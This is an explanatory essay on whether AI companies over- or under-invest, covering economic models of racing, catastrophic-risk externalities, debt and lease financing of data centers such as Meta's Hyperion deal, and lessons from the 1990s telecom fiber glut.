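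Entry can also be too low, because a new product may suit some customers better than anything already on sale while its seller collects only part of that gain. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) confirm that entry can be excessive under more general conditions, but find too little entry when newcomers increase their rivals' sales. Computing capacity resembles Mankiw and Whinston's identical products more closely than AI models do. However, Mankiw and Whinston's result is about the number of companies, while the dispute over AI is mostly about how much five established companies spend.

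*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (Kuhle, 2026) models people who buy education partly to become more productive and partly to outdo everyone else. When they all buy more, the average rises and their advantages over one another cancel out. If 40% of the reward comes from productivity and 60% from being ahead, each person invests until the last dollar returns a dollar to them, but that dollar adds only 40 cents to total income.

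Kuhle suggests that companies training chatbots are in the same position. If the reward rises exponentially with a model's skill, each improvement is worth more than the last, and a company spends as much as it can borrow. A few companies then collect most of the reward, and most of the others lose money. He cites Google, which planned $185 billion of capital spending for 2026, after cash flow of $165 billion in 2025. But a company with unusually good projects would also spend more than its cash flow, so borrowing alone doesn't show that companies are in a race. Kuhle does not test this analogy on data from AI companies, and it leaves out what users gain.

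### Direct evidence on AI models

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) compared business stealing among AI models with the gains to users. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share.

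This looks like a pure race. By their estimate, at least three-quarters of what labs spend on new model versions in a year only replaces what competitors have made obsolete. Yet buyers get a better model each time. When a lab improves its model, rivals lose profit, and buyers gain value that they don't pay for. Zhang and colleagues put the ratio of the rivals' loss to the buyers' gain at

$$\frac{1-s_0-s}{1-s} = \frac{1-0.19-0.27}{1-0.27} \approx 0.74$$

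Here $s$ is the share of a typical leading lab and $s_0$ is the share of alternatives to the leading labs, such as open-weight models. When a leading lab wins customers from those alternatives, no other leading lab loses profit. For every $100 that buyers gain, rivals lose $74, so an improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the lab that makes it. On this evidence, labs invest too little in better models.

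The assumptions about how buyers choose and how labs set prices guarantee that buyers gain more than rivals lose, as long as the outside alternatives have any customers. The data determine only how much more. Without the pricing assumption, the ratio of rivals' losses to buyers' gains is still below one, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89 for profit margins of 40–80%. The calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, although a simulation in which labs react to each other gave a result in the same direction. The calculation also leaves out buyers who can't switch easily, as well as data centers, where most of the money goes.

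### How little innovators keep

Across the economy, people have received very large benefits from new technology without paying for them. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much of the value of new technology American producers kept between 1948 and 2001. A 2004 version put the share at about 2%, with nearly all the rest going to customers through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus blames the high technology share prices of the 1990s on investors who overlooked this, like an alchemist who learns to make gold and expects it to stay expensive.

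If AI added $1 trillion of value, Nordhaus's 2% would be $20 billion in profit, on top of what the companies need to cover their costs and earn a normal return on capital. That is a reason for caution among investors who buy shares expecting exceptional profits. But 2% is an average over inventions of all kinds. The owner of a data center probably keeps more of the value than an inventor whose idea others can copy, because it charges for every hour that a customer uses.

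Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, estimated how much more research an economy should do. Earlier studies had found that the return on a dollar of company research averaged about 28 cents a year within the industry that paid for it, and almost a dollar when the industries that used the results were included. Jones and Williams used a cautious 30 cents, compared with 7 cents for ordinary capital. If the return falls in proportion as spending rises, research spending would have to be more than four times as high (30/7) for the two returns to be equal.

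Racing could lead to too much research, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas destroy the value of old ones. Jones and Williams account for both effects and show that the 30% is still a lower bound on the social return.

This is hard to apply to the AI build-out because most of the money buys equipment. Many people can use an idea at once, but computing capacity serving one customer isn't available to another. Epoch AI estimated that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and in Amodei's example a lab uses half its computing for training. On those figures, frontier research accounts for less than a quarter of AI computing. If a quarter of the spending returned 30% to society and the rest returned 10%, the average would be 15%, well above a 10% cost of capital. The average would stay above 10% as long as the rest returned more than about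 3%. Research spillovers could therefore make up for much overbuilding, though not for data centers that stand empty.

The extent of spillovers from AI research is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that after a lab moves ahead of the other leaders, 40–50% of its lead disappears within a year. Rivals may be learning from the leader, which is a spillover. They may also have been about to make the same advance, in which case several companies paid for the same discovery.

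### How much a planner would spend

Epoch AI built an economic model that combines these gains into a single figure. *GATE* (2025) describes a planner who runs the world economy and chooses each year how much people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research and other capital. The aim is to make consumption over all future years as valuable as possible today. The model works in a loop:

1. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
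2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay.
3. Output rises, and the planner invests part of the increase in more chips and research.

According to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about as much as the world invests in everything. The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, or 1.5% of the $25 trillion.

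The figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and the model assumes that enough computing power can eventually do all their tasks. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, and that year was worth the whole $50 trillion, the spending would return twice its cost. With less than a 50% chance of success, it would lose money on average. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that computing power leads to automation, which cannot be tested within the model.

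Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the figure down. They first assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed it. When they added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, the optimal level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, still some 40 times what the hyperscalers spent. The default version also forecast world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast review, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were incredulous.

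Critics object from both sides. The model leaves out the robots that manual work would need, the time businesses take to adopt a technology, and possible shortages of training data, all of which make the best level of investment look too large. Other objections suggest that the model's figure is too small, because it leaves out productivity growth outside AI and, some critics complain, doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very quickly. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that the result should move people somewhat toward thinking that AI investment is too low.

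The planner's lack of competitors is a more serious gap when judging whether companies' choices add up to too much or too little investment. No company in the model takes a rival's customers, duplicates a rival's training run or builds early for fear of being late. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, noted that it doesn't present the planner's choice as a stand-in for what a market would do. The model also omits prices, wages and interest rates, so it can't show whether investors would earn their money back, and spending $25 trillion could be right for the planner but bankrupt any company that tried it.

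### Rival countries

Governments want to avoid falling behind a rival country, and a company's accounts do not include the value of a national lead. A government may therefore offer tax breaks, cheap loans or faster permits that make otherwise unprofitable data centers profitable.

Government spending on AI can correct under-investment within one country, because its companies would otherwise ignore the security benefit. For the world, that benefit largely cancels out, since one country's lead is another's lag. In the contest model, two governments that each value the lead at 100 would spend 25 each. If both spent 5, each would still have an even chance and would save 20, but neither can easily check what the other is doing. Rivalry therefore raises total spending, and much of the increase is wasted globally unless the extra capacity is also put to productive use.

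Countries also spend on AI because they fear losing access to it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that countries need to be able to cope if foreign governments restrict frontier AI. It adds that access could also fail for financial reasons, because the labs are commercially fragile, with investment far ahead of earnings. Building domestic capacity as insurance can be sensible for a country, even though much of that capacity may duplicate what exists elsewhere and never earn back its cost. An analyst who compares total AI capex with AI revenue will count that unrecovered cost as a shortfall.

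### Harms that investors do not pay for

Data centers can bring noise and pollution to their neighbors, and *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an American survey in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months. These local harms are an argument for building somewhat less or building elsewhere.

Catastrophic risks are a stronger reason to think that companies may invest too much. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so the risk costs them about $1 billion a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reasons that competition should make AI companies invest heavily in preventing many ordinary accidents, but finds that the race for market dominance leads them to neglect research into rare catastrophic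 ones.

A race can make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, competition for the prize, and a shared danger that each company only partly takes into account. It also summarizes related models. In one, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two companies facing a shared risk of disaster choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, though slowing down is harder to sustain when each can hide what its systems can do. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. Adding competitors may therefore benefit customers but reduce safety.

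Charles Jones, who co-wrote the R&D research, calculated how much of this risk would be worth taking in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, each year of advancing AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than $g/\delta$ years of consumption, where $g$ is the growth and $\delta$ the risk, so the limit here is 10. Jones starts by valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with $\gamma$.

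| $\gamma$ | Years of advancing AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The 10% and 1% figures are assumptions, and Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. A company whose shareholders care only about money would never stop, because they would gain 10% a year and lose 1% on average. The company's choice differs from society's at some point in every row of the table, but in the first row only after 40 years.

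This argument for spending less applies to training more capable systems, but far less to the data centers that run existing models for hospitals or software firms, even though the same chips can do both. It also implies that companies spend too little on safety research, because the company that pays for it receives only a small part of the protection.

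## Who pays if the revenue comes late

A company that pays for data centers out of its own profits takes the whole loss if customers arrive late. If it borrows the money, or rents a building that someone else borrowed money to construct, lenders and landlords may take part of the loss. The hyperscalers now do much more of both. This shift affects who loses money from overbuilding, and it can also encourage overbuilding, because companies take bigger risks when others share the losses.

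### From profits to borrowing

For years the largest technology companies borrowed little because their operations brought in enough cash to pay for their investments. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an institution owned by central banks), found that the five hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt for their size than other American companies.

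In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the same for the whole of 2026. The paper's estimate of American AI investment from 2025 to 2032 rose from $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, in the March draft to $10.3 trillion, or 3.6%, in the version revised for the Brookings Institution in September. Both totals are based on projects that developers have planned, so they estimate how much money the plans need rather than how much lenders will provide.

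The companies have filled the gap in three main ways. One is selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of them in 2025, and by the end of September 2026 the usual five hyperscalers and SpaceX had sold about $254 billion more.

Hyperscalers also lease data centers from developers. Accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until it begins, so a company can promise decades of rent on an unfinished building without reporting a debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion in such leases at the five hyperscalers. The bond investor PIMCO put the total at $822 billion by May. The rent is due over many years, so the total should not be compared with a single year's capex. But Federal Reserve (2026) staff list the growth of leasing as one reason hyperscaler capex is an imperfect measure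 of the build-out.

The third source is private credit, in which funds raise money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers and lend it directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion and could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Much of this money goes to separate companies set up to own a single data center project.

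Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that outside investors would provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers needed from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion of private credit and $200 billion of corporate bonds. The six companies sold more than $200 billion of bonds in nine months of 2026. Either they are borrowing more than the bank expected or they have found bonds cheaper than private credit, and probably both are true.

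### Meta's Hyperion deal, step by step

Van Nieuwerburgh examines one project closely, a campus called Hyperion with about 2 gigawatts of capacity.

1. Meta began as the sole owner. At this stage it carried all the risk.
2. It sold 80% of the ownership to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The two now own the project through a joint venture named Beignet.
3. In October 2025 Beignet borrowed $27 billion from bond investors, against assets worth about $30 billion. Beignet is legally separate from Meta, so the bonds are not Meta's debt.
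4. Meta agreed to rent the campus from 2029 under five four-year leases in a row, which run until the bonds fall due in 2049. Beignet pays its bondholders out of the rent.
5. Meta may give up some or all of the campus at each renewal. The owners then put that part up for sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

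Suppose that in 2033 Beignet still owes $24 billion, the guaranteed minimum is also $24 billion, and Meta leaves. If the campus sells for $15 billion, Meta pays the other $9 billion and the bondholders are repaid in full. The next table shows who bears the loss in other cases.

| What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|
| Meta needs less capacity than it expected but renews | Meta, which pays rent on idle buildings |
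| Meta leaves, and the campus sells above the minimum but below its cost | Blue Owl and Meta, as owners |
| Meta leaves, and the campus sells below the minimum | Meta, which pays the gap, and the owners, who lose their stake |
| The same, but Meta cannot pay | The bondholders |

Bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta, which is why the rating agency S&P graded Beignet's bonds only one notch below Meta's own. Blue Owl has little money at stake relative to the project's size. Most of the risk stays with Meta, but its balance sheet shows neither the future rent nor the guarantee. Accounting rules allow this for now, although Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta is certain to owe one or the other.

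This arrangement costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid by borrowing directly. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta pays it through higher rent. In return, Meta can leave after four years, although the guarantee removes much of the value of leaving. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the larger benefit is that Meta still looks like a software company with few assets and little debt, which keeps its share price high. That benefit depends on shareholders scrutinizing a lease less than a bond.

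The $30 billion pays for buildings and power equipment but apparently not the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs, computing equipment for a 2-gigawatt campus would cost about $56 billion, and hyperscalers mostly buy that with their own money. Hyperion's lenders therefore do not seem to be financing five-year chips with 20-year bonds, but they do depend on the buildings suiting the chips of the 2040s. Server racks used to draw 5–10 kilowatts, and AI racks now draw more than 100, which many older data centers cannot handle without expensive rebuilding.

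Other landlords have weaker protection. If demand fell, a hyperscaler might move its work from leased buildings to ones it owns, so outside owners could lose their tenants first. Beignet's rent is expected to cover its debt payments only about 1.15 times, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese-language account of a podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh. If rent fell by more than about 13%, it would no longer cover those payments in full. When debt pays for 90% of a project, a 10% fall in the project's value wipes out the owners' equity.

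Van Nieuwerburgh said in the podcast that such structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and that banks hold around half of it. The rest is spread widely. The asset manager BlackRock raised $12.5 billion for a Meta data center project in 2026, and its bankers deliberately gave pension funds and insurers a larger share, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Many such investors buy data centers for steady rent, but the shares of listed data center landlords, which used to move about half as much as the stock market, now move about one for one with it.

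### What lenders and shareholders believe

The BIS bulletin found that lenders and shareholders seemed to disagree about AI. Private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and other borrowers 6.1, so lenders apparently considered AI companies about as risky as other borrowers. Share prices, however, implied enormous future profits, which should have made AI companies safer borrowers than most. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

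The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two markets price different companies. The loans averaged $169 million each and went to businesses that the data provider PitchBook classes as AI, big data or cloud technology. Most of the stock market's AI value belongs to very large companies that do not borrow in this way. Lenders and shareholders can also price a company differently even when they agree about its prospects. A small chance of becoming huge makes a start-up's shares valuable, but a lender gets no more than the promised interest however large the company grows.

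In a January bulletin that gave their own views, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. The BIS itself used stronger words in June. *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its annual report, lists the sustainability of AI investment among the main pressure points in the world economy. Fortune (2026) quotes the BIS's comparison with earlier investment booms, which ended in a reversal "inducing economy-wide recessions". In the meantime, analysts' forecasts of the five companies' 2026 capex had risen from about $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion by May, by PIMCO's count.

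### The tightening of autumn 2026

Companies around the world sold $113 billion of AI-related bonds in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. No AI company sold a highly rated bond in the American market in September. Even so, sales for the first nine months of 2026 were $466 billion, more than double the $216 billion for all of 2025.

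Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause. It said the largest companies had already borrowed heavily in the first half, permits and power supplies were holding up new projects, and a jump in interest rates had forced developers to renegotiate terms. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had passed 5%. The bank arranges bond sales of this kind, so it has an interest in playing down the drop, but its explanation fits the hyperscalers well.

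Bond buyers had been growing choosier since the summer. In August, 华尔街见闻 reported that almost every large new technology bond fell in price on its first day, although about two-thirds of new highly rated bonds normally do well in their first few days. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in late September investors were cautious about AI companies but bid eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms. Higher interest rates affect all of these borrowers, so rates cannot explain the difference.

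The cost is small for the strongest companies. Investors raised the extra yield they demand on hyperscalers' bonds by about 0.25 percentage points during 2026, compared with 0.04 points for highly rated companies in general. On $254 billion of bonds, 0.25 points is about $640 million a year, while Alphabet alone earned $26.2 billion in one quarter.

Smaller developers felt the rise in borrowing costs much more. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds with 7.875% interest at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount raises lenders' return, since they will get back a full dollar for every 98.5 cents they lent. All four risky data center bonds sold between July and early October went at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them, according to 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026). Having Meta as the tenant used to be enough to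 reassure investors, but now they also worry about whether the developer will finish on time.

Lenders have some reason to be cautious. Oracle sent the developer of its New Mexico data center, a company affiliated with Blue Owl, a notice of *force majeure* (events beyond its control) because the power supply was late, trying to postpone or escape its obligations. People familiar with the $18 billion loan behind the project thought Oracle would still owe the rent even if the power never came. But a banker expected some lenders to ask for stricter terms. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi, three large banks that had helped finance earlier projects, had already become more careful.

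Borrowing costs matter so much to developers because they borrow most of the money for their projects. Suppose a $100 project earns $12 a year and the developer borrows $75 of the cost. At 8% interest, the developer keeps $6 a year on its own $25, a return of 24%. At 11%, it keeps $3.75, a return of 15%. At 12%, it gains nothing from borrowing, because the loan costs as much as the project earns, and it still takes the first loss. Some projects were close to that point by early October.

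No major deal had collapsed by then, and developers were paying the higher rates to open sooner. Morgan Stanley expected more borrowing in the fourth quarter than in September, though no repeat of the first half's boom. It also forecast capex of $1.4 trillion for six companies in 2027, which would require them to borrow far more. Investors were still buying AI shares in November, when Anthropic raised almost $118 billion. But that was equity in one of the industry's best-known companies, so it is weak evidence of whether a small developer could get a loan.

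### Why borrowing can make a bad bet attractive

Shareholders have limited liability, so if their company fails, they lose what they invested but don't have to pay the rest of its debts. This can make a bad investment profitable for the people who decide on it.

Suppose a data center costs $100 to build. There is a 50% chance that demand is strong and the data center is worth $150 a year later. Otherwise it is worth $40. The average is $95, so an owner who pays the whole $100 expects to lose $5, and the data center should not be built.

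Now suppose the owner puts in $10 and borrows $90 at 10% interest. If demand is strong, the owner repays $99 and keeps $51. If demand is weak, the lenders take the $40 and the owner gets nothing. On average, the owner receives $25.50 for the $10 invested, and the lenders receive $69.50 for the $90 they lent. The owner has a good reason to build even though the building still loses $5 on average.

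| How the owner pays | Owner's average gain | Lenders' average gain | Taxpayers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | –$5 | – | – |
| Borrows $90 at 10% | +$15.50 | –$20.50 | – |
| Borrows $90 at 56%, the rate that covers the risk | –$5 | $0 | – |
| Borrows $90 at 5%, and the government repays the lenders in full if demand is weak | +$17.75 | +$4.50 | –$27.25 |

The third row matters most for AI. Lenders who know the risk charge enough to cover it, so the owner no longer gains from building. Limited liability therefore causes overbuilding only when lenders misjudge the risk or expect someone else to cover the losses. On this view, the tightening of autumn 2026 was healthy, because lenders were starting to charge weak projects more.

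Lenders can also pass the risk on to other investors. A bank that makes a loan in order to sell it has less reason to check how likely the borrower is to repay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that some data center lenders have begun to do this.

The argument applies least to the largest hyperscalers. At the end of 2025 Meta's debt was about 4% of its market value, so its shareholders would bear the losses from a bad investment long before its lenders did. Because of Meta's guarantee, the same is true of Hyperion. Companies in this position may overspend out of optimism or fear of rivals, but they are not gambling with lenders' money. Oracle, which has the weakest credit rating of the five, comes closer to doing so.

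Developers and neoclouds fit the example best, because they put in little of their own money and have few other businesses to draw on. A strong tenant reduces the risk to their lenders, but less so if it can leave after a few years.

AI labs have raised most of their money by selling shares, but their long-term computing contracts work much like debts. If a lab failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and cloud companies and landlords would be left with data centers built for a customer that no longer existed. Suppliers sometimes take on this risk explicitly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, with a backstop from the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI concludes from such deals that a shortage of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. That may be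 right, but the deals work partly by moving the risk of a lab's failure to companies that can afford the losses.

A lab with a valuable business also has a lot to lose. Amodei cited the risk of bankruptcy as his reason for buying less computing power than his own forecasts would justify. A lab is most tempted to gamble when it is already close to failing, since its shareholders have little left to lose.

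It is harder to establish whether anyone expects a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After immediate criticism, she clarified that she meant the private sector and government should each play their part (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026) that the government should not bail out large technology companies if the boom ends badly. In the example, a believable promise not to do so would raise the interest rate lenders charge from 5% to 56%, and the data center would not get built. But a government could refuse to save a technology company and still feel forced to save the banks that had lent to its landlords. The rising cost of AI debt suggests that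 most lenders are not counting on either kind of rescue.

### What a sharp fall would do to the economy

If companies cut their AI spending suddenly, builders and equipment makers would lose orders. Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now". The March draft attributes essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI investment, but Wachter and Wachter attributed only about a fifth of growth over the whole year to AI. Both figures overstate what the country would lose, because some of the money pays for imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP, and some of the workers and savings would otherwise have gone into other projects. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in the autumn that the technology companies' bond sales were crowding out other borrowers and helping to push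 up interest rates.

For a rough estimate, suppose the five hyperscalers halved their capex from $800 billion to $400 billion. The cut equals about 1.3% of American GDP. If half of the cut came from spending on imports and foreign sites, GDP would drop by about 0.65%.

Households would also spend less as their shares lost value. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute estimates that a $10 trillion fall in wealth would reduce consumption by about $200 billion, or two cents for each dollar lost. That is also about 0.65% of GDP, so the two effects together would reduce GDP by roughly 1.3%.

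Taking 1.3 points off 2025's growth of 2.2% would leave the economy growing slowly, short of the recession that the BIS warned of in June. A drop of that size is close to what followed past investment booms in the BIS bulletin, where growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. A recession becomes likely if the first losses cause others, for example because laid-off workers spend less or companies outside technology postpone investments. Other countries would be affected too, since foreign investors own many American shares. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the BIS on that danger.

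The estimates leave out lenders' losses, which are the hardest to judge. If investors lost a tenth of the $1.4 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh counts, about half of the $140 billion loss would fall on banks. Banks that lose money lend less to everyone else. Van Nieuwerburgh considers it too early to call the debt a threat to the whole financial system, but no public record shows which banks, insurers and pension funds hold it, or which of them would have to pay if a tenant left.

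## The dot-com and telecom boom as a comparison

Lenders have financed an overbuilt network before, in the American telecom boom of the late 1990s. People often conflate that boom with the dot-com boom, which overlapped with it and collapsed at the same time, but the two went wrong in different ways. Dot-com investors bid up the shares of young internet companies to prices that the companies' earnings never justified. Telecom companies built far more network capacity than their customers could use, mostly in fiber-optic cable. The dot-com boom is the closer comparison for the dispute over AI share prices, and the telecom boom is the closer one for the dispute over data centers.

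### Shares and cables

Ofek and Richardson calculated in *DotCom Mania* that American internet shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, and that these gains had disappeared by the end of 2000. Venture capital funds put about $105 billion into American start-ups that year. The Nasdaq composite, an index weighted toward technology companies, fell 78%, from 5,049 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, went public in February 2000 and shut down that November. Webvan, an online grocer, spent about $800 million before it went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon survived, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value and took about ten years to recover.

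According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), the telecom boom began in 1997, turned to bust in 2000, and resulted from changes in technology and regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local and long-distance markets to new competitors. Over the next five years, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly with borrowed money. By early 2002, dozens of companies had laid nearly 40 million miles of fiber in the United States (*Is glut killing fiber optic firms*, Deseret News).

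Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, the second-largest American long-distance company, followed in July after admitting to billions of dollars of false accounting, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. According to Noam (2006), the telecom industry worldwide had run up over $1 trillion of debt, its shares lost $4 trillion in value, and its capital investment fell by half. Michael Powell, then the chief American telecom regulator, told the Senate in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002) that nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs.

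### Doubling every hundred days

The companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, by the journalist Yochi Dreazen, traced the claim to UUNet, a carrier that WorldCom owned. UUNet's chief scientist gave the figure to a software company for a white paper in 1997, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. A UUNet executive was still using it in September 2000. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its network as traffic.

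The claim was true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online and traffic doubled every three or four months. Growth then returned to about 100% a year, as Andrew Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed from the records of individual networks. Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, had published this finding with his colleague Kerry Coffman in 1998, before most of the money was spent. The forecast was therefore poor even on the evidence available at the time.

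Simple arithmetic would also have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Internet backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had grown 16-fold each year, as that rate implies, then by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

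New equipment made the mistake much more expensive. Engineers had learned to send many colors of light through one strand of fiber, each carrying its own stream of data. Odlyzko estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the miles of long-distance fiber grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand grew about a hundredfold. The table compares this growth with the two growth rates for traffic.

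| End of 1997 to end of 2001 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Traffic, if it doubled every 100 days | about 25,000 |
| Traffic, if it doubled every year | 16 |
| Miles of long-distance fiber | 5 |
| Data that one strand could carry | about 100 |
| Data that all the fiber could carry | about 500 |

A company that believed the first row would have expected a severe shortage even after all this building. James Crowe, who ran the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the supply of fiber could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, had written in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used".

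Odlyzko had evidence against that as well. In December 1998, the Swiss academic network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year over almost five years, while capacity grew 165% a year. Users found new uses for the network, but the added capacity did not lastingly speed this up.

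Dreazen reports that WorldCom said in its defense that the figure described the demand it saw from internet service providers. These companies bought capacity to sell internet access to the public, so their orders reflected their own forecasts. A carrier could have a full order book while ordinary users' traffic grew at a fraction of the claimed rate. Cloud companies' orders from AI labs have the same weakness, since Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are about 65 times what its customers have promised to buy.

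The price of capacity fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before September 2002. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its price fell 65% would have lost 30% of its revenue. Customers' use of the internet and the telecom industry's total revenue both kept growing through the crash, as Odlyzko noted. Long-distance carriers and equipment makers took most of the losses. A boom can therefore fail even while demand doubles every year, if the builders have planned for much more.

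### Loans from suppliers

Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending customers the money to buy from them, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000. Nortel and Cisco had promised billions more.

Suppose a supplier makes equipment for $60 and sells it for $100 to a new carrier, which pays entirely with a loan from the supplier. The supplier reports a $40 profit although it has received no cash. If the carrier fails before repaying anything and the supplier recovers $20 by reselling the equipment, the supplier has lost $40 overall. Until then, its accounts show growing sales, which encourage the supplier to expand and investors to pay more for its shares.

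Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company that provided wireless internet connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, shortly after Lucent refused it a further payment. A bankruptcy judge later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to take equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report the sales. The judge ordered Lucent to return $188 million. Lucent's shares fell from more than $80 in 1999 to less than $1 in 2002.

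Carriers also traded network capacity with each other. Suppose one company owned a cable from New York to Chicago and another owned one from Chicago to Denver. If each gave the other the right to use its cable, both could advertise a network from New York to Denver. Some carriers, including Qwest, booked revenue from such swaps although little or no money changed hands overall.

### How much of the fiber was wasted

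In September 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fiber installed across the country, according to figures from the research firm Telegeography quoted by Dreazen. This famous number overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable lies in securing the route and digging the trench, so a sensible company installs many more strands than it needs. Suppose the trench costs $90 and each of 20 strands costs 50 cents. A company that uses one strand is using 5% of its fiber, but leaving out the other 19 would have saved only 9.5% of the cost.

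Some people denied at the time that there was a glut. eWeek's *Study: fiber glut running out fast* reported that the consultancy TeleChoice had found 63% of major routes at or near capacity and expected demand to use up the fiber as early as 2003 or 2004. This finding is compatible with a glut if TeleChoice counted only "lit" fiber, meaning fiber with lasers and switches attached. A route could be full by that measure and still have hundreds of unused strands in the ground, which the owner could light for much less than the cost of digging again. TeleChoice's forecast was wrong because it underestimated this unused fiber.

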